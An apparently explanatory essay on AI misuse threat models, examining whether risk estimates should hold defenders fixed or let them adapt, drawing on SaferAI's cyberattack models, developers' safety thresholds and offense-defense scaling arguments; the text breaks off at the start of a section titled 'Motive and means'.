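# Fixed or Adapting Defenders in AI Misuse Threat Models

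## Threat models and what they assume about defenders

An AI misuse threat model describes who could deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, what steps they would take, which defenses they would meet and what damage would follow. Misuse excludes accidents and AI systems that escape human control. Common subjects are computer intrusion, fraud, biological weapons and election manipulation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a threat model as a model of one possible causal pathway to harm. The paper divides the pathway into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), gets into an arms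 manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state.

A story like this becomes a risk estimate when someone attaches numbers to its steps. Governments increasingly want such estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act, a California law and the commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method mostly open. Such estimates need more than tests of what an AI system can do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a capability exists, but the harm also depends on who uses the system, against which targets, and how well those targets can protect themselves.

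Every estimate includes some assumption, stated or not, about defenders such as software vendors, banks, hospitals and police. This is the model's defender assumption.

### Four factors and where defenses enter them

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk from misuse into four factors, a scheme that their research group, SaferAI, has applied to nine kinds of cyberattack:

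expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented case, a hundred criminal groups try to break into the networks of small firms to extort money. Each group makes 20 attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 2,000 attempts, 100 successes and an expected harm of $100 million a year.

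The probability of success usually condenses the most detail into one number. An attack has several necessary steps, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and spreading to other machines, and it fails if any one of them fails. The modeler therefore multiplies the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Five steps with a 55% chance each give an overall chance of about 5%. If AI raised the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance would rise by more than half, to almost 8%. If defenders lowered it to 50% at every step, the overall chance would fall to about 3%. In practice, modelers ask experts for a range at each step and have a computer draw thousands of combinations to get a spread of possible harms around the expected one.

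*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same kind of multiplication to a rarer and deadlier event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Its six factors include the number of people with suitable training and money, the share of them who would try, and the deaths if an outbreak takes off. Its central estimate is that AI systems able to coach both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from roughly 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges around these figures are very wide, with an upper end of about 13% for the yearly chance with AI.

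Defenses act on all four factors. The threat of prison deters some would-be attackers. Account bans and seized servers limit how often the rest can try. Spam filters, software patches and staff training make attacks less likely to succeed, and backups or quick repairs reduce the harm when one does. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by where they interrupt the pathway to harm: avoidance makes harmful use harder or costlier, defense stops the use from causing a first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. They call these measures adaptation, which they define as changes in society that reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The term excludes making the AI system refuse dangerous requests and restricting who can use it.

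A filter that halves the success rate also makes the crime less profitable, so some groups will give up. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure this link between the probability of success and the number of attackers. An estimate that multiplies the factors as if they were independent will tend to understate both the benefit of a good defense and the harm if it fails.

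### Five assumptions about defenders

To estimate what AI changes, the modeler fills in the factors a second time for attackers who have it. Uplift is the increase in their success, speed, scale or reach that is due to AI. For the defenders over the same period, there are five main possibilities, running from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Defenses are absent. The model contains attackers and targets, and nobody resists. Anyone who reads a score from an undefended test environment as a measure of real-world danger makes this assumption.
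2. Defenses stay fixed at today's level while attackers gain AI. This is the fixed-defense assumption, also known as the static-world assumption.
3. Defenses improve on trend, at a pace that owes nothing to what attackers do. If the success rate of attacks falls by a tenth each year, 5% today becomes 4.5% next year and about 4% the year after.
4. Defenders react to attacks. They change their methods after an attack has shown them something new, and the change takes time. The response lag is the time between a new form of attack and a defense in wide use against it.
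5. Defenders anticipate attackers. They act on a forecast of what attackers will do, before the attack comes, and the attackers may be forecasting too.

Righetti's model belongs mainly under the second heading. Its estimates hold "absent further mitigations", and it uses the same values with and without AI for operational success (which covers getting past the screening of DNA orders and avoiding the police), the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that follow.

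Bernardi and colleagues describe the difference between the last two assumptions as one between reactive and proactive adaptation. Either kind of defender co-evolves with attackers if the attackers respond in turn. Reactive adaptation calls for a rate model, which treats attack and defense as processes that run at set speeds, such as finding flaws and patching them. Queueing models are one family of rate models. Proactive adaptation calls for a strategic model, in which each side chooses its action based on what it expects the other to do.

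Many estimates stop at the second assumption partly for technical reasons. A common tool for this work is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which one-way arrows show which variables influence which. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent a loop, and a defender who reacts creates one, because the attack changes the defense, which changes the next attack. Murray and colleagues chose a static network because their horizon was one year and data were scarce. That choice is reasonable if little can change within the year, but weaker if attackers or defenders can change their methods several times in that period.

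### The same example with fixed and with reacting defenders

Suppose the extortion groups gain AI. Fifty new groups join the original hundred, and each group makes 40 attempts a year instead of 20, for a total of 6,000. For simplicity, the harm per success stays at $1 million. If defenses don't change, one attempt in twenty still succeeds, so the estimate is 300 successes and $300 million in harm a year, three times the figures without AI.

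The 5% success rate depends partly on how quickly defenders respond to new methods, though. Suppose that before AI, attackers came up with one new method a year and all switched to it. For the first three months, 14% of attempts succeeded. By then most firms had a defense against it, and only 2% succeeded over the remaining nine months. The average for the year is still 5%, but the modeler can now examine how it would change if attackers came up with methods faster or defenders responded faster.

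| Assumption | New method every | Response lag | Average success | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 months | 3 months | 5% | $100 million |
| AI, defenses fixed at today's level | not modeled | not modeled | 5% | $300 million |
| AI, defenders react faster | 12 months | 1 month | 3% | $180 million |
| AI, attackers innovate faster, defenders react as before | 4 months | 3 months | 11% | $660 million |
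| AI, both sides three times as fast | 4 months | 1 month | 5% | $300 million |

If the surge in attacks prompts firms to respond within one month, the fixed-defense estimate is too high by two thirds. If AI instead lets attackers change methods every four months while firms still need three months to catch up, the estimate is less than half the true figure. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the share of time in which attackers hold a method that defenders have not yet answered, which is the response lag divided by the interval between new methods. If the lag and the interval shrink in proportion, that share stays the same and the fixed estimate is exactly right, even though both sides are changing faster than before.

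The table also shows that uplift depends on the defenders as well as the AI system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, from volume uplift, the ratio of the number of attacks with AI to the number without it. It also defines target uplift, the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. In the example, volume uplift is 3 in every row with AI. The attackers in the last two rows have the same tools and the same pace of invention, but their efficacy uplift is 2.2 against the slow defenders and 1 against the fast ones.

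A broader term for this comparison is the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit attacks. The phrase comes from strategic and military studies, where it refers to the investment each side needs to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains. The term is now used more loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds it applied to the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage, and difficulty or efficiency, and concludes that the useful question is which way AI shifts the balance, regardless of who has the advantage now. The answer may vary by type of misuse, because the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, according to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah,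 2024).

### What exactly stays fixed

"We hold defenses constant" can mean fixing the level of defense or fixing how defenders respond to attacks, and past data make the two easy to confuse. To describe cybercrime without AI, Murray and colleagues rely mostly on statistics from roughly the last two to three years, before attackers used AI widely. They also describe attackers, defenders and law enforcement as constantly adapting to one another. For instance, the ransomware group Cl0p once both encrypted and stole its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. A success rate taken from such a period already includes the effects of defenders' reactions.

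In the example, a modeler who assumes that the 5% success rate will continue is holding the level of defense fixed, and estimates $300 million in harm. One who assumes that defenders will continue to take three months to respond is holding their response time fixed, and estimates $660 million once attackers change methods every four months. A third, who assumes that nobody ever counters a new method, keeps the success rate at 14% all year and estimates $840 million. All three could truthfully say that they held defenses constant, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost three.

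The confusion can also inflate an estimate. An expert asked how an attacker with AI would fare against current defenses may well picture the first weeks of a new method. If the modeler applies that success rate to the whole year, the estimate leaves out the response defenders would have made by doing what they did last year, without any new effort or AI of their own.

Frozen defenses also differ from a frozen counterfactual baseline, which is the set of tools an attacker is assumed to have without the AI system under assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses such a baseline. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. (This wording may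 change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.) The baseline fixes only the attacker's other tools, so a modeler using it could still hold vaccines, the screening of DNA orders and hospital capacity at any level or allow them to improve.

The baseline is the level of harm that the modeler subtracts to find how much a new AI system adds. With fixed defenses, the extortion groups cause $300 million of harm a year with the new system and $100 million with no AI at all, so AI adds $200 million. If the groups already had older AI tools that would have brought the harm to $250 million, the new system adds only $50 million. The defenses are the same in both calculations, so someone who objects that 2021 is too old a baseline could still accept the model's treatment of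 defenders. The two choices are connected when the question is how much AI as a whole adds to risk. Defenders also lack AI in the no-AI baseline, so the estimate of harm with AI should account for whatever defenders gain from it.

A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without advanced AI to grow scarce as attackers adopt it in ways outsiders cannot see. Estimates of uplift may then have to come from experiments in which participants attempt a task with or without an AI system. These experiments can isolate what AI adds to an attacker's skill, but they need not include a defender. The trial that Righetti uses to define one capability threshold would measure whether science graduates can complete a virology procedure in a laboratory within three months. Righetti's model includes getting past order screening and avoiding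 detection as a separate factor, so even a perfect trial result would not settle what to assume about defenders.

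## The case for holding defenses fixed

Many modelers hold defenses fixed at today's level as a simplification, which doesn't require believing that defenses will stay the same. Murray and colleagues, for example, expect both attackers and defenders to keep adapting, but they still hold defenses fixed in their models of cyberattacks. Many of the reasons for this simplification apply even if everyone expects defenses to improve.

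### Isolating the AI system's contribution

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system wants to know what difference the system will make. In practice, attackers and defenders both change what they do, and the observed harm reflects both changes. Holding defenses fixed separates the effect of the attackers' changes from that of the defenders', much as an experimenter changes one variable at a time.

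The extortion groups from the earlier example caused $100 million of harm a year before AI and $300 million with AI against today's defenses. If firms learned to answer new methods in one month instead of three, the figure with AI was $180 million. In that last case the crime statistics would show a rise of $80 million, which has two parts:

recorded change = effect of attackers' AI at today's defenses + effect of better defenses

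$80 million = $200 million − $120 million

A modeler who reported only the $80 million would leave out most of what AI had done for the attackers. Real statistics are harder to break down than the invented ones used here. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that AI capabilities and attack figures are changing at the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in the figures to any particular level of capability.

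But the split depends on the order of events. Suppose firms had sped up first, while attackers still had no AI. Harm would have fallen to $60 million, and AI would then have raised it to $180 million, an increase of $120 million instead of $200 million. Harm triples in either order, but only because AI in this example changes nothing except the number of attempts. The ratio alone is also a poor guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. An assessor who follows that advice has to state which defenses the figure assumes, and today's are the only ones anyone can observe.

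The method isolates the effect of attackers' use of AI, so the $200 million is a gross figure. Defenders can use the same system to find and repair weaknesses, and calculating its net effect also requires an estimate of how much it helps the firms under attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tells developers to weigh that benefit too in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

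### Comparing one release with the next

A fixed reference also reveals risk that builds up slowly. Suppose each of five successive AI releases raises risk by 10% over the last, and a company adds safeguards whenever a release raises risk by more than 25%. The company would never act if it compared each release only with the one before. The increase over the starting point, however, passes 25% at the third release and compounds to 61% by the fifth.

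| Release | Increase over the previous release | Risk, defenses fixed (start = 100) | Risk, defenses improving (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 99 |
| 2 | 10% | 121 | 98 |
| 3 | 10% | 133 | 97 |
| 4 | 10% | 146 | 96 |
| 5 | 10% | 161 | 95 |

Multiplying the five increases together would give the total only if assessors had measured each one in the same way. The releases may come from different companies, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers share no common baseline. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises while every comparison with a shifting baseline looks harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the same danger "risk creep".

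These warnings concern the tools that assessors compare a new model against, but the same argument applies to defenses. In the last column of the table, defenders cut harm by a tenth between releases. Total risk gradually falls to 95, and an assessor who updated the assumed defenses each time would find no cause for concern. The assessor would be right about the harm but would miss that the models had become far more useful to attackers and that safety now depended on defenders continuing to improve at the same pace. If they stopped, each further release would increase risk by the full 10%.

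For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues exclude from their models any benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which another AI system grades the answers. Changing the grader would make the old scores useless for comparison. Risk estimates in a series likewise can't be compared if the assumed defenses change between them.

However, a fixed reference becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) credits a fixed baseline year with preventing a "shifting goalpost", but adds that it may be too inflexible to last as the wider risk changes. An estimate made in 2030 against the defenses of 2025 would be a poor guide to the harm to expect in 2030. Price indexes have the same problem because they use a basket of goods that people gradually stop buying. Statisticians update the basket from time to time and calculate one period with both the old and the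 new, which keeps the series continuous. Risk modelers could update their defenses in the same way, by estimating the risk from at least one model release against both the old and the new defenses.

### What developers' thresholds hold fixed

Developers of the most capable models use fixed references in their own safety policies, though mostly not for defenses. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Several thresholds are based on marginal risk, the difference between what attackers could do with the model and without it. This comparison is appealing because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains, a model that anyone can download adds little if it only repeats what people already get easily elsewhere. The paper also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and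 that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm may follow later.

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a 2021 baseline twice, in the biological threshold and in choosing which dangers to track. To be tracked, a danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the 2021 comparison in the second of its three risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons. The lowest tier compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" without specifying a year.

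The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 includes a reference year only in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for existing weapons has no reference year, but according to the Forum's biosafety brief, Anthropic's previous threshold for helping people with basic scientific training compared access to the model with the online resources of 2023. Amazon's threshold, according to the same brief, refers to other "publicly available research or tools", so its reference changes whenever someone publishes a better tool.

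All these dates fix only the attacker's alternatives, so an assessor could give the hypothetical novice the tools of 2021 but assume the defenses of 2026.

The thresholds for cyberattacks do mention defenders, but the level of defense they refer to changes over time. In both OpenAI documents, the threshold depends on whether a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One of Meta's thresholds refers to a corporate network protected according to best practice, such as having every software update installed. But the Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on what counts as best practice, and expects some of today's advanced capabilities to become ordinary tools of defense. If a model can break into a network hardened to the standard of 2025, and ordinary firms are better protected by 2027, a model with exactly the same ability may no longer cross the threshold.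 A changing standard follows the real danger more closely than a fixed one would, but it doesn't allow the two models to be compared.

Another of Meta's thresholds cannot be applied if defenders are held fixed. The threshold is whether a model can find and reliably exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them", so an assessor must estimate the speed of both the model and the defenders.

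Commercial pressure also works against fixed references. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer that holds to one may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In an earlier version of its policy, it promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

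Both companies have a point, since one developer's restraint may achieve little if others release the same capability. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline includes rivals' behavior, each company could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline prevents companies from using their rivals' expected recklessness to justify their own.

### The SaferAI models

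The most detailed example of the fixed-defense assumption is the set of nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025. They built the models in six steps:

1. They chose attack scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and kept those that were realistic, historically common and likely to benefit from AI.
2. They broke each scenario into the four factors of expected harm, and the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
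3. They estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
4. They picked two benchmarks to stand for AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
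6. They combined the answers by random sampling from the ranges that the experts gave.

The scenarios range from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5). The table gives estimates of how the best AI systems of October 2025 affect expected harm. Those systems are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

| Attacker level | Attack | Target | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
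| 1 | Fraudulent emails | Organizations with money or valuable data | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Organizations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Organizations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Organizations with money or valuable data | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small firms | Higher |
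| 3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Government and defense bodies | Lower |

AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI raised expected harm mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more damaging or more likely to succeed.

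The two decreases probably reflect the method more than the effect of AI. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the others, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The model's answers suggested that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower than those estimated without AI, and this lowered the average by cutting off the costliest outcomes.

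In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated specialists' probability estimates were, on average, within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the result in seven scenarios is more credible than its size.

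In the fifth step of the methodology, experts answer questions about which AI capabilities would help attackers overcome the existing defenses at each stage, and which defenses would hold regardless. The methodology doesn't cover what defenders might do next in similar detail. Murray and colleagues say this is because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They add that others could easily extend the models, and call for work on how defenders adapt.

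The argument that defenders move after attackers only partly justifies leaving defenders' responses out of a model, because it doesn't establish how long the delay is. A model that covers one year loses little by ignoring defenders who follow two years behind, but if they follow a month behind, it leaves out most of what they do that year. The case for holding defenses fixed therefore depends on separate evidence about how long adoption takes.

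A stronger reason to hold defenses fixed is that varying them would require much more work from experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The small-firm ransomware model has ten factors, and each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates in each of two rounds. A single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. If defenders' AI could also be at any of five levels, each factor would need 25 estimates, or 250 per round for the whole model.

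They would also have little evidence. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims can report only the attacks they notice, and data on success rates by type of attacker and defender are scarce. The full grid might add more guesswork than information. But it would be feasible to ask for just two cases, today's defenses and one plausible improvement, which would take 100 estimates a round.

Leaving defenders out also makes the models harder to test. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are useful partly because they can turn out wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't appear, someone should review the model. But if the model holds defenses fixed, the damage may also be missing because defenders improved. To tell whether that happened or the model was wrong, a reviewer would need a record of how defenses changed over the same period.

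### Test environments without defenders

Much of the evidence about AI hacking comes from tests without defenders. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI system attempts a long attack, from the first break-in to a final objective. The Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of defenders as one reason range results may not carry over to real networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used ranges without active defenders when it examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

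Testing a model on an undefended cyber range assumes that there are no defenders, which is a stronger assumption than that defenders don't adapt. A real company that did nothing new this year would still have staff watching for alarms and disconnecting infected machines. Success on an undefended range shows that a model can carry out the steps of an attack, but not how often it would complete them before somebody noticed.

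Like a fixed reference year, a cyber range with no active defenders makes two models easy to compare, because both face the same network. Adding a human security team would weaken the comparison, because the score would depend on who was on duty. Testers could avoid this problem with an automated defender that always follows the same rules. This would hold fixed how defenders respond, which is closer to what a real company does from one year to the next than having no defenders respond at all.

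### Defenses that nobody has built

Forecasts of better defenses often depend on plans that can fail. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises, for the threshold on novel weapons, to draft recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers. A model that counted early detection as a defense on that basis would include a system that governments have yet to approve, pay for and build. In the extortion example, a modeler who assumed the one-month response would predict $180 million of harm, but the actual harm would be $300 million if the firms failed to speed up.

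Developers are already this cautious about their own safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they typically ask first whether a model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards, and only then whether their safeguards make it acceptable to deploy. OpenAI runs its capability tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse a dangerous request. The same order would suit defenses in the wider world, with modelers counting each defense only once it exists and someone has tested it. The Forum leans toward this approach in its biosafety brief, where it asks assessors to account for *existing* protections along the route to a biological weapon, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

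The argument is strongest for sudden harms. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers whose severe effects come immediately or that nobody could feasibly remedy, and the Forum notes that such harms may leave no time for reactive measures. When one attack could kill thousands of people, a defense that arrives afterward does little for the first victims. However, defenses prepared in advance, such as a stock of vaccines, can still change between the assessment and the attack.

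However, refusing all credit for planned improvements is also a forecast, because it gives each of them a probability of zero. If the firms in the example had an even chance of speeding up, the best single estimate would be the expected harm of $240 million, rather than $180 million or $300 million. People who use $300 million usually do so because they would rather overestimate the harm than underestimate it.

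### Whether the assumption is cautious

Caution of this kind is common in AI safety policy. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Fixed defenses look like the same sort of precaution. Defenders will probably improve, so an estimate that ignores the improvement should come out too high. (Whether too high is the safer mistake depends on the decision that the estimate serves.)

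The estimate is too high only if defenses do not get worse, as measured against the methods attackers will be using by then. A firm that keeps all its current defenses can still become easier to rob if attackers switch to methods those defenses were not built to catch. In the extortion example, when attackers changed methods faster and firms responded no faster than before, harm reached $660 million, more than twice the supposedly cautious figure. The defenses themselves can also weaken, for instance when a budget cut leaves nobody to install updates.

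Published knowledge seldom disappears, so an attacker in 2026 can do nearly everything that was possible with the tools of 2021, and more. Measuring a new model against the older tools will therefore tend to overstate what the model adds, which gives an assessor good reason to call the 2021 tools a cautious baseline. The assessor can't assume the same of frozen defenses, because real defenses can weaken without money, staff and maintenance.

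Other parts of an estimate may also understate risk. Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates total risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and their simulated experts gave lower figures than the human experts did. Assuming fixed defenses may offset these errors or add to them, and nobody can tell which from the assumption alone.

A modeler who wants a cautious estimate can include a case in which defenses decline. If 7% of the extortion groups' attempts succeeded instead of 5%, the groups would cause $420 million of harm a year. The estimates would then range from $180 million, with faster defenders, to $420 million, and the fixed-defense figure of $300 million would be the midpoint rather than the upper limit.

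## The case that fixed defenses overstate risk

People who think fixed-defense estimates are too high expect something like the $180 million case, in which firms learn to answer a new method of attack within a month. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI capability that helps attackers also helps defenders.
2. Defenders have the motive and the means to use it.
3. They use it before most of the harm occurs.

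If all three hold, attackers will meet better defenses than the estimate assumes, so the estimate will be too high. Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI to make crime worse, because harm in the $180 million case is still 80% higher than before AI. The argument also assumes that attackers don't respond by changing methods faster.

### Whether the same tools help both sides

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They treat AI as a tool that will spread gradually through society, as electricity did, rather than as an impending superintelligence. One of their main examples is software security, where defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own code before anyone exploits them. Google added language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to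 see what makes it fail. They see similar uses in screening orders for dangerous DNA and in spotting coordinated propaganda. They warn that making AI models useless for such work could backfire, because determined attackers would train their own and defenders would have nothing to match them.

Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have the easier task. Exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything, and defenders may have to work across several organizations and keep revising what they do.

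Which consideration matters more depends on the case. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a procedure for finding out. They designed it for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. It estimates their marginal risk in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
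2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could counter the added risk with new or modified defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An assessor who stops after the fourth step has estimated risk against fixed defenses. In the fifth step, the assessor corrects that estimate by anticipating how defenses will change in response. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They conclude only that each of those six is insufficient on its own to show added risk, not that it is wrong.

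They then tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because defenders can use the same models and have better access to the systems. For sexual images that people make of others without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable and the available defenses weak. The first premise fails in this case because the image models run on a phone, nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, and a victim gains no protection from having an image generator too. Platforms can take down the images, but people can still share them through anonymous and encrypted channels.

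Kapoor and colleagues' favorable conclusion about software flaws depends on three assumptions: defenders will keep better access to the best tools, defenders will invest in using them, and more capable models will not shift the balance dramatically. When they wrote in February 2024, they knew of no attacker who had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. AI systems have become much better at finding flaws since then, so the assumptions need checking again.

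### Why attackers may gain first

Two sides with the same tool may not benefit equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D, with each side searching independently. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold:

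zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

If the attacker and defender each find two of ten flaws, the attacker expects to hold 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. The table continues the calculation as AI improves both sides' searches. The last column, which is not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, shows the result if the defender still finds only two.

| Flaws the attacker finds (of 10) | Zero-days, defender finds equally many | Zero-days, defender fixed at 2 |
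|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

The attacker gains at first because two sides that each find only a few flaws seldom find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement on both sides leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The fixed-defense figure is too high in every row after the first, including rows where the attacker is better off than at the start. Fixed-defense estimates can therefore overstate risk even if AI currently favors attackers.

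The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the period and that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it, though real users may be slow to install the fix. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they instead use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the attacker ends up with fewer zero-days than in the model.

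The defender's eventual advantage also depends on covering every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce 20, so growth on both sides always favors the attacker. But a hundred missiles against the original ten interceptors would produce 92 hits, so holding the defense fixed exaggerates the damage even when growth on both sides favors the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens for later work, so their models don't show whether growth on both sides would eventually favor the defender in those cases.

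### Defenses that need no AI

Defenders can also improve without using AI, so the conclusion may hold even where the first premise fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore favor email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They argue the same about biological weapons, where an attacker with good instructions still has to obtain materials and equipment.

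One way to search for such measures is the framework of Bernardi and colleagues, which divides them into avoidance, defense and remedy. In their election example, the harmful use is making and spreading fake recordings of a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. To avoid this use, governments can criminalize election interference, and social networks can require proof that a human is behind each account. The first harm occurs when voters believe the fakes. Defenses against it include detection software, records of where a photo or video came from, and corrections by other users, all of which can reduce the number of people deceived. The wider damage is an election result that no longer reflects what voters want, or a public that stops trusting elections. As a remedy, an impartial investigation can restore some of that trust, and in an extreme case the government can hold the vote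 again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

No single measure has to be very good. If avoidance, defense and remedy each removed a fifth of the harm that reached them, only about half would remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). For the extortion groups, that would reduce $300 million to $154 million. Some measures have side effects, though. A campaign that teaches voters to distrust recordings could add to the "liar's dividend" that Bernardi and colleagues mention, the chance for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fake once people believe nobody can tell the difference.

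Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. Their framework shows where defenses could improve, but a modeler still needs a reason to think somebody will improve them in time.

### Motive and means

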